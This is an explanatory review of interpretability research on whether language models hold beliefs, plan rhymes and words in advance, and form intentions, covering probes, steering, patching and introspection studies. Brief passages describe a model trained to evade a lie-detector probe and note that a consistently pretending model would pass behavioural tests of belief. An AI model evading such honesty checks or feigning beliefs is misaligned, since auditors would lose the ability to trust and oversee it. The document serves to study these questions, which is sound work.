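The first objection is that a model may not use what a probe can decode, as in the animal experiment. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a truth probe to someone who predicts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and forecasting the opposite. The forecasts would be accurate and based entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle wouldn't believe them and would still buy shares based on his own wrong predictions.

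A second objection is that probes can learn features of their training data. The word "not", the order of two numbers and the setting of a story could make a probe look better or worse than it is. In the experiments on implanted facts, the probes may have responded to the style of the synthetic documents.

Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede raise a third objection in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*. Calling a decoded state a belief assumes we already know how beliefs differ from similar states, and philosophers draw many of these distinctions by looking at behaviour. Their main example is *acceptance*, which Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it, as a lawyer may accept a client's story for the length of a trial. Acceptances guide what people do, cover many subjects and have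 to be fairly coherent, so a state could do well on most tests of belief and still be an acceptance.

Friedman and Duede propose telling belief from acceptance by varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances change with the stakes. Suppose a user tells a coding agent that all the tests pass. The agent may rely on that when editing a comment, but run the tests itself before deleting the only backup. There is no reason to expect an ordinary truth probe, trained on plain facts, to give different readings for belief and acceptance. Friedman and Duede think that designing data to train a probe for this distinction would be a research project in itself.

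They borrow an analogy from neuroscience. Nobody could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather, but someone who has watched birds flap their wings can ask what feathers contribute. In another of their examples, biologists applied electric fields to the whole bodies of electric fish to study how the fish process signals. The biologists then watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produces much narrower signals. When they applied these narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

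### What decoding is good for

The first two objections call for better experiments. Researchers can change the activations that a probe reads, as Marks and Tegmark did, and compare each probe with a classifier that sees only the text. But changing activations can still give ambiguous results. The direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from likely and unlikely text was a poor guide to truth, yet it scored 0.70 when they used it to make Llama 2 13B call false statements true. They suspect this is because likely statements about Spanish words are nearly always true. Testing the same direction on negated sentences would help to show whether its effect depends on truth or likelihood.

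Friedman and Duede's objection is strongest against anyone who relies on probes alone. They accept research on activations, but think it should start from behaviour and can't be the largest part of the explanation. Behavioural evidence alone can also mislead, because a model that pretends consistently would pass Smolin and Wilder's test of belief, and only evidence from inside the model might reveal the pretence. The fish example also supports using both kinds of evidence, since the biologists learned which signals to try by observing the hunt, but needed further experiments to find the mechanism.

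A probe can therefore be useful as a warning. If it classifies a model's assertion as false, an auditor has a reason to look more closely, even without being sure that the probe measures belief. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) recommends combining such readings with other checks in an audit. Its experiments included a model trained to evade the reading, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a model is honest.

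A probe's failure may also reflect its training data rather than the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found a general truth direction in a model on which narrowly trained probes had failed. In tests of planning, a probe that can't predict the next rhyme may likewise have been trained on too few poems.

Decoding is also a quick way to decide where to intervene. A large model has thousands of combinations of layer and position, and testing each one would take a long time. Ma and Rui used probes to narrow the positions to patch from the whole poem to two, the last word of a line and the line break that follows it.

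## Changing a planned word inside the model

If a model has planned the last word of a line, changing that plan before the model starts the line should change both the last word and the words leading up to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried this with the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Several groups have since run similar experiments on models with public weights and disagree about how common planning is.

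### The rabbit experiment

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected Claude to improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. To check, they used a cross-layer transcoder to trace the features that had contributed to "rabbit". Unlike in an ordinary transcoder, each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the output of several later layers.

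Some of the most important features were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for words that could end that line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features made Claude more likely to write "rabbit" when it reached the end of the line.

The "rabbit" features had also contributed to the word "like", through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote that the man's hunger "was a powerful habit". This is the best evidence that the plan shaped the whole line, because "like a starving" leads naturally to an animal and "a powerful" doesn't.

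The researchers also injected words that Claude had no reason to plan. At the line break in 25 randomly sampled poems, they added the "rabbit" feature or a "green" feature taken from another poem. Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" with the "green" feature and "a lone white rabbit" with the "rabbit" feature. Neither ending rhymes with "light", but both lines make sense. One "rabbit" injection produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

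Finally, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token position at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead or the transcoder may have missed the plan, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Claude's weights are also private, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model.

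### Where open models keep the rhyme

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an expensive chip, even for a fairly small model. Maar and colleagues used ordinary steering instead, which let them test 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ing". They used 85 lines per sound to compute the average difference in activations between one sound and another, and kept the other 20 as test prompts. They then added this difference to the activations at a single token, sampled 50 second lines for each test prompt and counted how many ended in the new sound.

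Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

Steering at the line break, the position that mattered in Claude, had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. This matches the patching results described earlier, in which Ma and Rui could decode the rhyme at the line break in several models but could redirect only Gemma-3-27B there, in up to 63% of completions. They also replaced the activations in every layer at once, in 14 models. At the last word, this changed the rhyme in 76% of completions for Qwen3-32B, 85% for Gemma-3-27B and 75% for Llama-3.1-70B. At the line break, it changed the rhyme in 67% of completions for Gemma-3-27B,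 but only 1% for Qwen3-32B, 2% for Llama-3.1-70B and at most 7% for each of the other 11 models.

In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controls the rhyme changes partway through the layers. Patching at the last word works in the early layers and stops working around layer 30, which is also where patching at the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced this change to a few attention heads. (A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer.) They ranked the heads by how much attention each paid from the line break to the last word, and then tested the top ones in two steps:

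1. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's activation replaced by one from a different rhyme, and recorded what the chosen heads added at the line break.
2. They ran the original prompt again with nothing changed except those heads, whose output they replaced with the recorded version.

With five heads, the model switched to the new rhyme in 57% of completions, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Five randomly chosen heads had no effect. Adding more heads didn't raise the rate, which fell to 32% with 15 heads. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found that two heads accounted for most of the effect of steering on the next word in the four couplets they examined.

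Ma and Rui left open whether Gemma-3-27B uses the line break in ordinary writing. Maar and colleagues inserted nothing into the same model, but prevented it from attending to particular tokens of the first line. When it could attend to neither the last word nor the line break, it mostly failed to rhyme. It still rhymed well when it could attend to either one, although its second lines led up to the rhyme best when it could attend to both. The model therefore seems to use the line break in ordinary writing, as a second source of information it can also get from the last word.

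These models mostly store information about a sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B between "night" and "light", which rhyme, so that only the word would change. The largest change in probability was about 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 50 in the larger one. Planning a specific word, as Claude did with "rabbit", may therefore require a larger or more capable model.

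### Whether the rest of the line leads up to the rhyme

A model might store a rhyme early but not use it until the last word. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no features that met their definition of planning. Two groups of features helped produce "habit". One responded to sounds such as "et", and the other to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features for "habit" itself had an effect only immediately before the model wrote it. Gemma apparently improvised the word, which was also one of the two candidate rhymes found in Claude.

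Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, studied Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B using public cross-layer transcoders. In one prompt, a line ended in "about" and the next line was complete except for its last word. Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" rose from almost zero to 46%, but only when the injection was at the last token of the prompt. The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of Claude's planning site. A corrected version from July 2026 reports that the same change at the line break has no effect in these models. An intervention that works only immediately before the word is evidence of improvisation, so the corrected result agrees with that of Nainani and colleagues.

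Maar and colleagues tested the words in between more directly, with what they call *regeneration*. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a first line ending in "reddish brick" and writes a second, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick".
3. The same model completes "And stood for years, enduring every", with nothing to indicate that the line came from a couplet.
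4. They count how often the new last word rhymes with "brick".
5. They compare this with how often the other rhyme sounds turn up by chance.

If the model had ignored the rhyme until the end, the shortened line would lead to a word like "trick" no more often than to a word with some other rhyme. All 23 models did better than chance. The researchers then repeated the test with steered lines. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", for instance, Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to theirs. The test doesn't show how early the preparation starts, though, since "golden" alone would make "light" more likely.

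Hanna and Ameisen used a different test on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights and found that the models did little to prepare for a rhyme. Given 985 first lines, the largest model wrote a rhyming second line about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme sound by −3 and those for a new sound by 7. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

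To see whether the rest of the line had adapted to the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then gave each shortened line back to the model while still steering towards the new rhyme. Although steering had changed the middle of the line more than random sampling does, at least in the 8B and 14B models, the model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the steered line than from the original. When they stopped steering, it completed even the steered line with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

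The features that Hanna and Ameisen traced may explain this. The larger Qwen3 models write most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end, features that mark the approaching end of the line make the model attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon.

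This makes it debatable whether steering at the last word of the first line reveals a plan. A model that has read "wing" will represent how the word sounds, whether or not it has planned the next line. Suppose a poet writes a line without planning its ending and looks back at the previous line only when choosing the last word. If someone had secretly changed "wing" to "light", the poet would end on a different rhyme without having planned either. Hanna and Ameisen count the stored sound as forward planning because it causes the rhyme several tokens later. That fits their definition, but a "rabbit" feature is much better evidence of a goal, because the word "rabbit" does not appear in the first line.

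Qwen3-14B sometimes prepares a short phrase. In a few couplets, features for a specific word such as "night" were active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used features like these to steer the model toward a chosen word in ordinary prose. The model sometimes led into the word well, as in "a recurring dream", but only about 10% of its outputs contained the word, made sense and had changed to fit it.

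### Planning in single sentences and code

Planning is easier to find when the planned word is closer to the word that depends on it. Hanna and Ameisen had Claude write descriptions of 458 jobs and objects, such as one that calls for "an accountant", and rewrote them where necessary. They checked whether each model wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models sometimes wrote "an" where it was needed, and only the 14B model did so more than 80% of the time.

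Switching off the features for the planned noun made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the models had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

The "accountant" features work largely by activating other features that promote "an", rather than by promoting it directly as a word that often appears with "accountant". When the researchers boosted the noun features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker. Boosting also helped the 4B and 8B models, which had far fewer noun features active when they made mistakes than when they were right. These models seem to have the mechanism but often fail to activate it.

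The results varied between tasks. In sentences that required "there is 1", the smaller models could work out the number but wrote "there are 1 dog". Models with 8 billion or more parameters always chose the right verb. Even the largest model had trouble choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and changing the features for the planned noun had little effect on this task. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task and have no general planning mechanism.

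Maar and colleagues found some planning in how all 23 of their models chose between "a" and "an". They steered answers between pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale" by changing an activation at the end of the question. This changed some of the nouns and shifted the balance between "an" and "a" in the expected direction. However, their steering vectors came from the average difference in activations between questions about elephants and questions about whales. If a model separately represented that the answer would begin with a vowel, the vector would have changed that representation too, and the article could have changed even if the planned noun had no effect on it.

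A smaller experiment on Gemma-3-27B partly addresses this. The model read that there were 7 keys and that 4 were lost, and had to complete an answer beginning "Now there". Steering towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers wrote "is" for the model instead of steering it, it never continued with "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. This example was unusually favourable, as steering from 3 towards 1 changed the number only 9% of the time across the test questions. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb about half the time but never the number. Writing "is" for the model also wouldn't work as a check on every model, because Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3-14B tends to write "1" after a wrong "is".

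Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B's code, using 60 simple Python problems that the model could solve. In one, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which Python calls item 1 because it counts from 0. A feature that promoted "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, eight tokens ahead of the "1" itself. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

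The researchers classified the instruction-tuned model as planning on 13 of the 60 problems and improvising on 11, and the other 36 received neither label. The base version of the model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one of its failures, the base model had features for both the correct next step and a wrong one, and it produced the right formula once the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong step. They infer that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan rather than creating the ability to plan. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 13 problems, all chosen because the tuned model could solve them.

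### Why one study finds planning everywhere

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion parameters or more, while Hanna and Ameisen find that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion. The table compares what each study required of the words between the plan and the planned word.

| Study | Models | Requirement for the words in between | Verdict |
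|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | They change to suit the new last word | Planned-word features in about half of the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | They change when a feature for the exact later word is suppressed | Improvises the couplet, plans on 13 of 60 coding problems |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | They lead back to the rhyme more often than chance | All models plan, larger ones more |
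| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | They suit the new rhyme better than the original words did | Reliable for "an" only at 14B, little planning in couplets |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | None | Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break |
| Jacopin | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B | None | The choice takes effect just before the last word |

The choice of models doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B. An important difference between the couplet tests is that Maar and colleagues delete the first line, so the shortened second line is the model's only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and continue to steer, so the model can still look up the rhyme there.

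Suppose, for illustration, that "golden" raises the chance of an "-ight" word from 5% to 20% when the model has no other clue. The regeneration test would detect this easily. If steering had already made the model likely to choose an "-ight" word, "golden" might add only a few percentage points, and Hanna and Ameisen would see little difference between the lines. Their steering was also less complete, because they identified rhyme features with a rule that missed a fair number of them, while steering with an average difference changes everything that distinguishes the two groups of lines.

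The studies also set different thresholds for planning. For articles, Maar and colleagues count any shift in the right direction, while Hanna and Ameisen look for a model that usually gets "an" right. Their findings on this point differ little. Both found that planning gets stronger with model size, and Hanna and Ameisen saw the beginnings of it in their 4B and 8B models.

Nainani and colleagues use the strictest criterion, since they require a feature for the exact word. A model that had fixed the sound "-it" but not which word, "habit" or "rabbit", would fail their test, although it could do well on regeneration.

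Ma and Rui's verdict applies only to the line break, where they looked for a site. When Maar and colleagues also steered at the line break, they found the same models responding. Qwen and Llama models still use the rhyme sound, but they get it from the last word of the first line.

Overall, the open models in these studies keep a rhyme sound available and use it when they choose the last word of a line. In many of them, the sound also affects some of the words just before that. Choosing a particular word in advance and building the whole line towards it is much harder, and the clear evidence for it comes from Claude.

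### Weaknesses of steering and patching

Steering may create the behaviour that researchers are looking for. Claude's line about a "verdant green" meadow shows that it can write towards a word once the feature for that word is active at the line break, but not that it activates such features by itself. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence, because Claude had activated that feature by itself and suppressing it changed the line.

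Even suppression can mislead, because disturbing a feature can change a program for reasons other than removing a plan. In another of their coding problems, Nainani and colleagues asked for a function to find the *n*th tetrahedral number, and the correct formula included the term *n* + 2. They report that Gemma-2-2B was planning the "2" as early as the word "find" in the prompt, because suppressing a feature for "2" there led to a different and incorrect program. The feature met both parts of their definition, but it could not have been a plan for this formula, because "find" comes before the name of the number and activations contain no information from later tokens. The model may have formed a real plan later in the text.

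Stronger interventions are more likely to damage the model as well as change its plan. When Nainani and colleagues subtracted a feature with a multiplier of 100, one program became the word "the" repeated over and over. They excluded such cases, but slight damage is hard to distinguish from the loss of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen chose their multipliers of −3 and 7 by hand and report that their results on prose were sensitive to the strength of steering. Maar and colleagues picked the layer and position where steering worked best for each model and pair of rhymes, so their success rates are close to the best their method can achieve. Ma and Rui reduced the risk of damage by inserting activations that the model had produced itself, at their natural strength. They also showed that inserting zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence didn't produce the new rhyme.

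An average difference can also include differences in meaning that the researchers didn't intend to capture. Many "-ight" words, such as "night", "light" and "bright", are related in meaning. Steering towards "-ight" may therefore change the next line's topic to light as well as changing its sound, and the line would then lead to "light" even if the model hadn't planned the rhyme. Maar and colleagues could test this by computing the vector only from lines that end in unrelated words, such as "kite" and "write".

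Negative results are no easier to interpret. If an intervention has no effect, the model may not have a plan, or the researchers may have changed the wrong thing. Jacopin tried six other ways of changing the rhyme in Gemma-2-2B, including steering with average differences, and none worked. Maar and colleagues succeeded with average differences in equally small models, though with different prompts. Jacopin now claims only that the six attempts failed. A transcoder can also miss features, and a plan stored in several places could survive a change to one of them.

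Finally, the tasks are short and the models are weak by current standards. A couplet requires planning about eight tokens ahead, and most of the code examples are a line or two long. The largest model in the follow-ups is Llama-3.1-70B, and Ma and Rui tested only where it stores the rhyme. None of these studies tested backward planning in an open model with more than 32 billion parameters. Few transcoders exist for large open models, although regeneration and patching don't need them.

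Leading models may well plan more, for reasons other than size. Hanna and Ameisen point out that pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant". A model that learns from its own output, as in reinforcement learning, has to continue from whatever it wrote. If it writes "a", it has to use a different noun or make a grammatical mistake, so choosing the noun first is more useful.

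## Tests of intention, from behaviour and from internal states

A planned rhyme shows that a model can prepare for a later word. A model might also aim at something outside its own text, such as getting a user to see a doctor. To test for such an aim, an experimenter can guarantee the outcome the model supposedly aims for and see whether it still acts the same way. This test follows from Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, and they applied it to game-playing programs and GPT-4.

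### Guaranteeing the outcome

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then placed the coin directly in front of the character. The program still ran on to the end of the level. A second program, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it. By Ward and colleagues' test, only the second program intended to get the coin. A full test would also have to guarantee the coin together with other outcomes, which isn't practical, so the first program's result shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for running to the end.

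Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4 in short conversations. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical attention.

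In another conversation, the system prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once. The user asked what to have for breakfast, and GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 just agreed that it was a good choice. It kept hinting when the question mentioned an apple instead, which shows that mentioning just any fruit wasn't enough to stop the hints.

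GPT-4 could also pursue a means to this goal. In a longer version, the prompt said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user said "monkey", it went back to asking for the fruit.

These are single conversations with a model that is now several generations old, and Ward and colleagues counted any change in the meaning of a reply as a change of policy. A simpler explanation for the heart attack case is that doctors may give different advice to someone who is waiting for an ambulance and someone who hasn't called one, and GPT-4 may have learned which advice goes with which situation. The banana game is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4's training data can't have included much advice on how to make people say "banana".

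### When the guarantee changes something else

The naive test gave an implausible result in one of Ward and colleagues' conversations. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained instructions for making something dangerous, and it did. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user named the dangerous thing and claimed to know already how to make it, GPT-4 refused. GPT-4 changed its behaviour when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the naive test implies that it had translated the text in order to teach the user something dangerous.

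Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with anything dangerous until the user named the danger, just as Louis didn't realise that the pedestrian was his uncle. In that case, it didn't intend to teach the user. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the user's explicit mention of the danger led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they think the teaching might have been intentional.

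The test can't decide between these readings because the added sentence did two things at once. It guaranteed the outcome, and it also named the danger. McCarthy's function had the same problem, since raising *x* could also raise *y*. A tester could separate the two changes by trying all four combinations:

| Sentence added to the request | Names the danger | Guarantees the outcome |
|---|---|---|
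| None | No | No |
| The user already knows everything in the text | No | Yes |
| The user has no idea how to make the dangerous thing | Yes | No |
| The user already knows how to make the dangerous thing | Yes | Yes |

If the model refused only in the last two cases, naming the danger would explain the refusal, and the test would give no reason to think the model wanted to teach anyone. The tester should also reword each sentence and sample many replies to find out how much the replies vary when nothing important has changed.

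Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues used a control of this kind in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked models factual questions after a false statement, such as that the capital of France is New York, and measured how much more strongly the activations represented the right answer than the wrong one. For Gemma-3-27B, the typical score was 0.45 with no added statement and −0.35 with the false one. In the control, where the prompt said only that New York is a city, the score was 0.34, so mentioning the wrong answer accounted for only a small part of the drop.

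### Measuring goal-directedness

The guarantee test gives a yes-or-no verdict on one outcome. Goal-directedness is a related property that comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure it by how much better we can predict an agent's actions if we assume that it is pursuing a certain goal. For a single decision, the measure is:

MEG = max E[ln π*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)]

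- *d* is the agent's action, *s* is what it observes, and *n* is the number of actions available.
- π* is a model of an agent that pursues the goal with some level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. The maximum is over all levels of success.
- E is the average over what the agent actually does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives this an 80% chance, so the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because always avoiding it is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

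Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of intention. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best routes through a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target area, these routes scored lower for reaching it, because more of the possible routes ended there anyway.

The choice of goal matters even more. If we describe goals in terms of an agent's own actions, any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score, because we can always invent a goal that rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. The measure also can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. On the original CoinRun levels, the first program would have looked as if it wanted the coin, and the researchers had to move the coin to find out that it didn't.

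A low score may just mean that an agent is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers gave it a separate task of measuring a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that well every time. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the model's real towers 16.5 cm. The real towers are 1.5 cm taller than random and the simulated ones 3 cm taller, so the model's score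 is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, although none of the tasks scored this way had more than five blocks. Models often took too few measurements when they also had to build a tower, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. This may reflect a lack of ability rather than motivation, since a model could be good at each part of a task but bad at deciding how much effort each part deserves.

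Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence. They asked a model to build a tower of 15 blocks, made the tower fall partway through, and recorded whether the model started again or gave up. This is relevant to commitment, which the guarantee test does not cover.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the score depends on which goal the researcher writes down. On this account, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This objection is fair for scores from a single situation, but an experimenter can replace the cheese with bread, as Ward and colleagues replaced the banana with an apple. Such changes can narrow down what an agent wants but can't identify it exactly, because there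 will always be further goals to rule out.

### Comparing an agent's moves with its map

An agent that moves away from its goal may not want to reach it, or may be wrong about where the goal is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by decoding how the agent represented its surroundings. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square, choosing one move at a time.

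Arghal and colleagues used some of the grids to test whether the model wanted something only as a means to its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. So it treated the key mostly, but not entirely, as a means. They suggest that the model was still drawn to the key because, in its training text, keys usually help players make progress in games.

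The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations before it started to reason. On 11 × 11 grids, the probes got about 76% of squares right. The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map.

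However, there are only four moves, and often more than one is good, so even a map of some other grid would make some mistakes look like good moves by chance. Arghal and colleagues could measure how often this happens by scoring the same moves against maps decoded from other grids. In nearly all conditions, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one.

They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. At best, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes often run straight for several squares.

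Arghal and colleagues had less success changing the model's choices. They patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. Patching single layers at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. The decoded map and plan therefore meet the information condition, but there is no good evidence that they meet the use condition.

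Several of the same researchers extended this work using a grid with a key and a door. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier.

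The point at which a model's preference stops changing is weak evidence of commitment in Bratman's sense, because any series of changing preferences has a last change, and we can identify it only afterwards. Testing whether the preference resists pressure is more informative. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning that said its second choice was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the second choice. When the probability was at least 95%, it still switched 62.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% across all cases when the added sentence was neutral. The preference was harder to change at higher probabilities, but one sentence was still usually enough to change it. The model may have treated that sentence as its own change of mind, because it appeared in the model's reasoning.

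Changing the activations had much less effect. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. In this model, the written reasoning seems to determine much of the decision.

### A word put in the model's mouth

People can usually tell whether they meant to say something. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can do this, and what they rely on to judge. Lindsey gave a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but then wrote the reply for the model, using a random word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it normally said that it had been an accident.

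Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added a direction for "bread" to the activations while the model was reading the sentence, before the point where the word appeared. The model now tended to accept the word as intentional and even made up a reason for it. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls:

- Adding a direction for an unrelated word was a check on whether any disturbance would have the same effect.
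- Adding the matching direction only after the reply, while the model read the question about it, did not have a similar effect.
- Asking the model to copy out the sentence was a check on whether the added direction had overwritten what it read.

In Claude Opus 4.1, adding the matching direction significantly reduced how often the model called the word an accident, but only in a limited range of layers around the middle. Of the models tested, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions, measured against the lower of the rates with no added direction and with an unrelated one. In a separate test, the model had to report that a concept had been added to its activations and name it. Opus 4.1 succeeded on only about 20% of trials, although it never reported an added concept in 100 trials without one.

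The experiment is good evidence that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant a word, but weaker evidence that those activations contain intentions. Lindsey filled in the word, so the added state did not cause the model to output "bread" and only affected its later answers about the word. The added direction may also have made the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a natural reply. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because a model can copy a sentence correctly while associating it with something else. A more direct test of intention would be to let the model choose its own word, remove the state that led to the choice, and see whether the model then denied meaning the word.

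### States that direct later output

Another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), changed states that did affect the model's later behaviour. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. They could then swap two concepts by exchanging how strongly the activations point in the two directions, leaving everything else unchanged.

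One of their experiments is close to a test of intention. Claude read a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with a single letter. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but before the reply, the directions for "repeat" were strongly active only in the happy version and those for "switch" only in the sad one. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" directions reversed the answer in both versions. The researchers weren't simply inserting the answer, because they swapped strategies rather than letters.

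A similar swap changed a planned rhyme from "fight" to "light" and also changed the word before it. Swaps also changed factual answers. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

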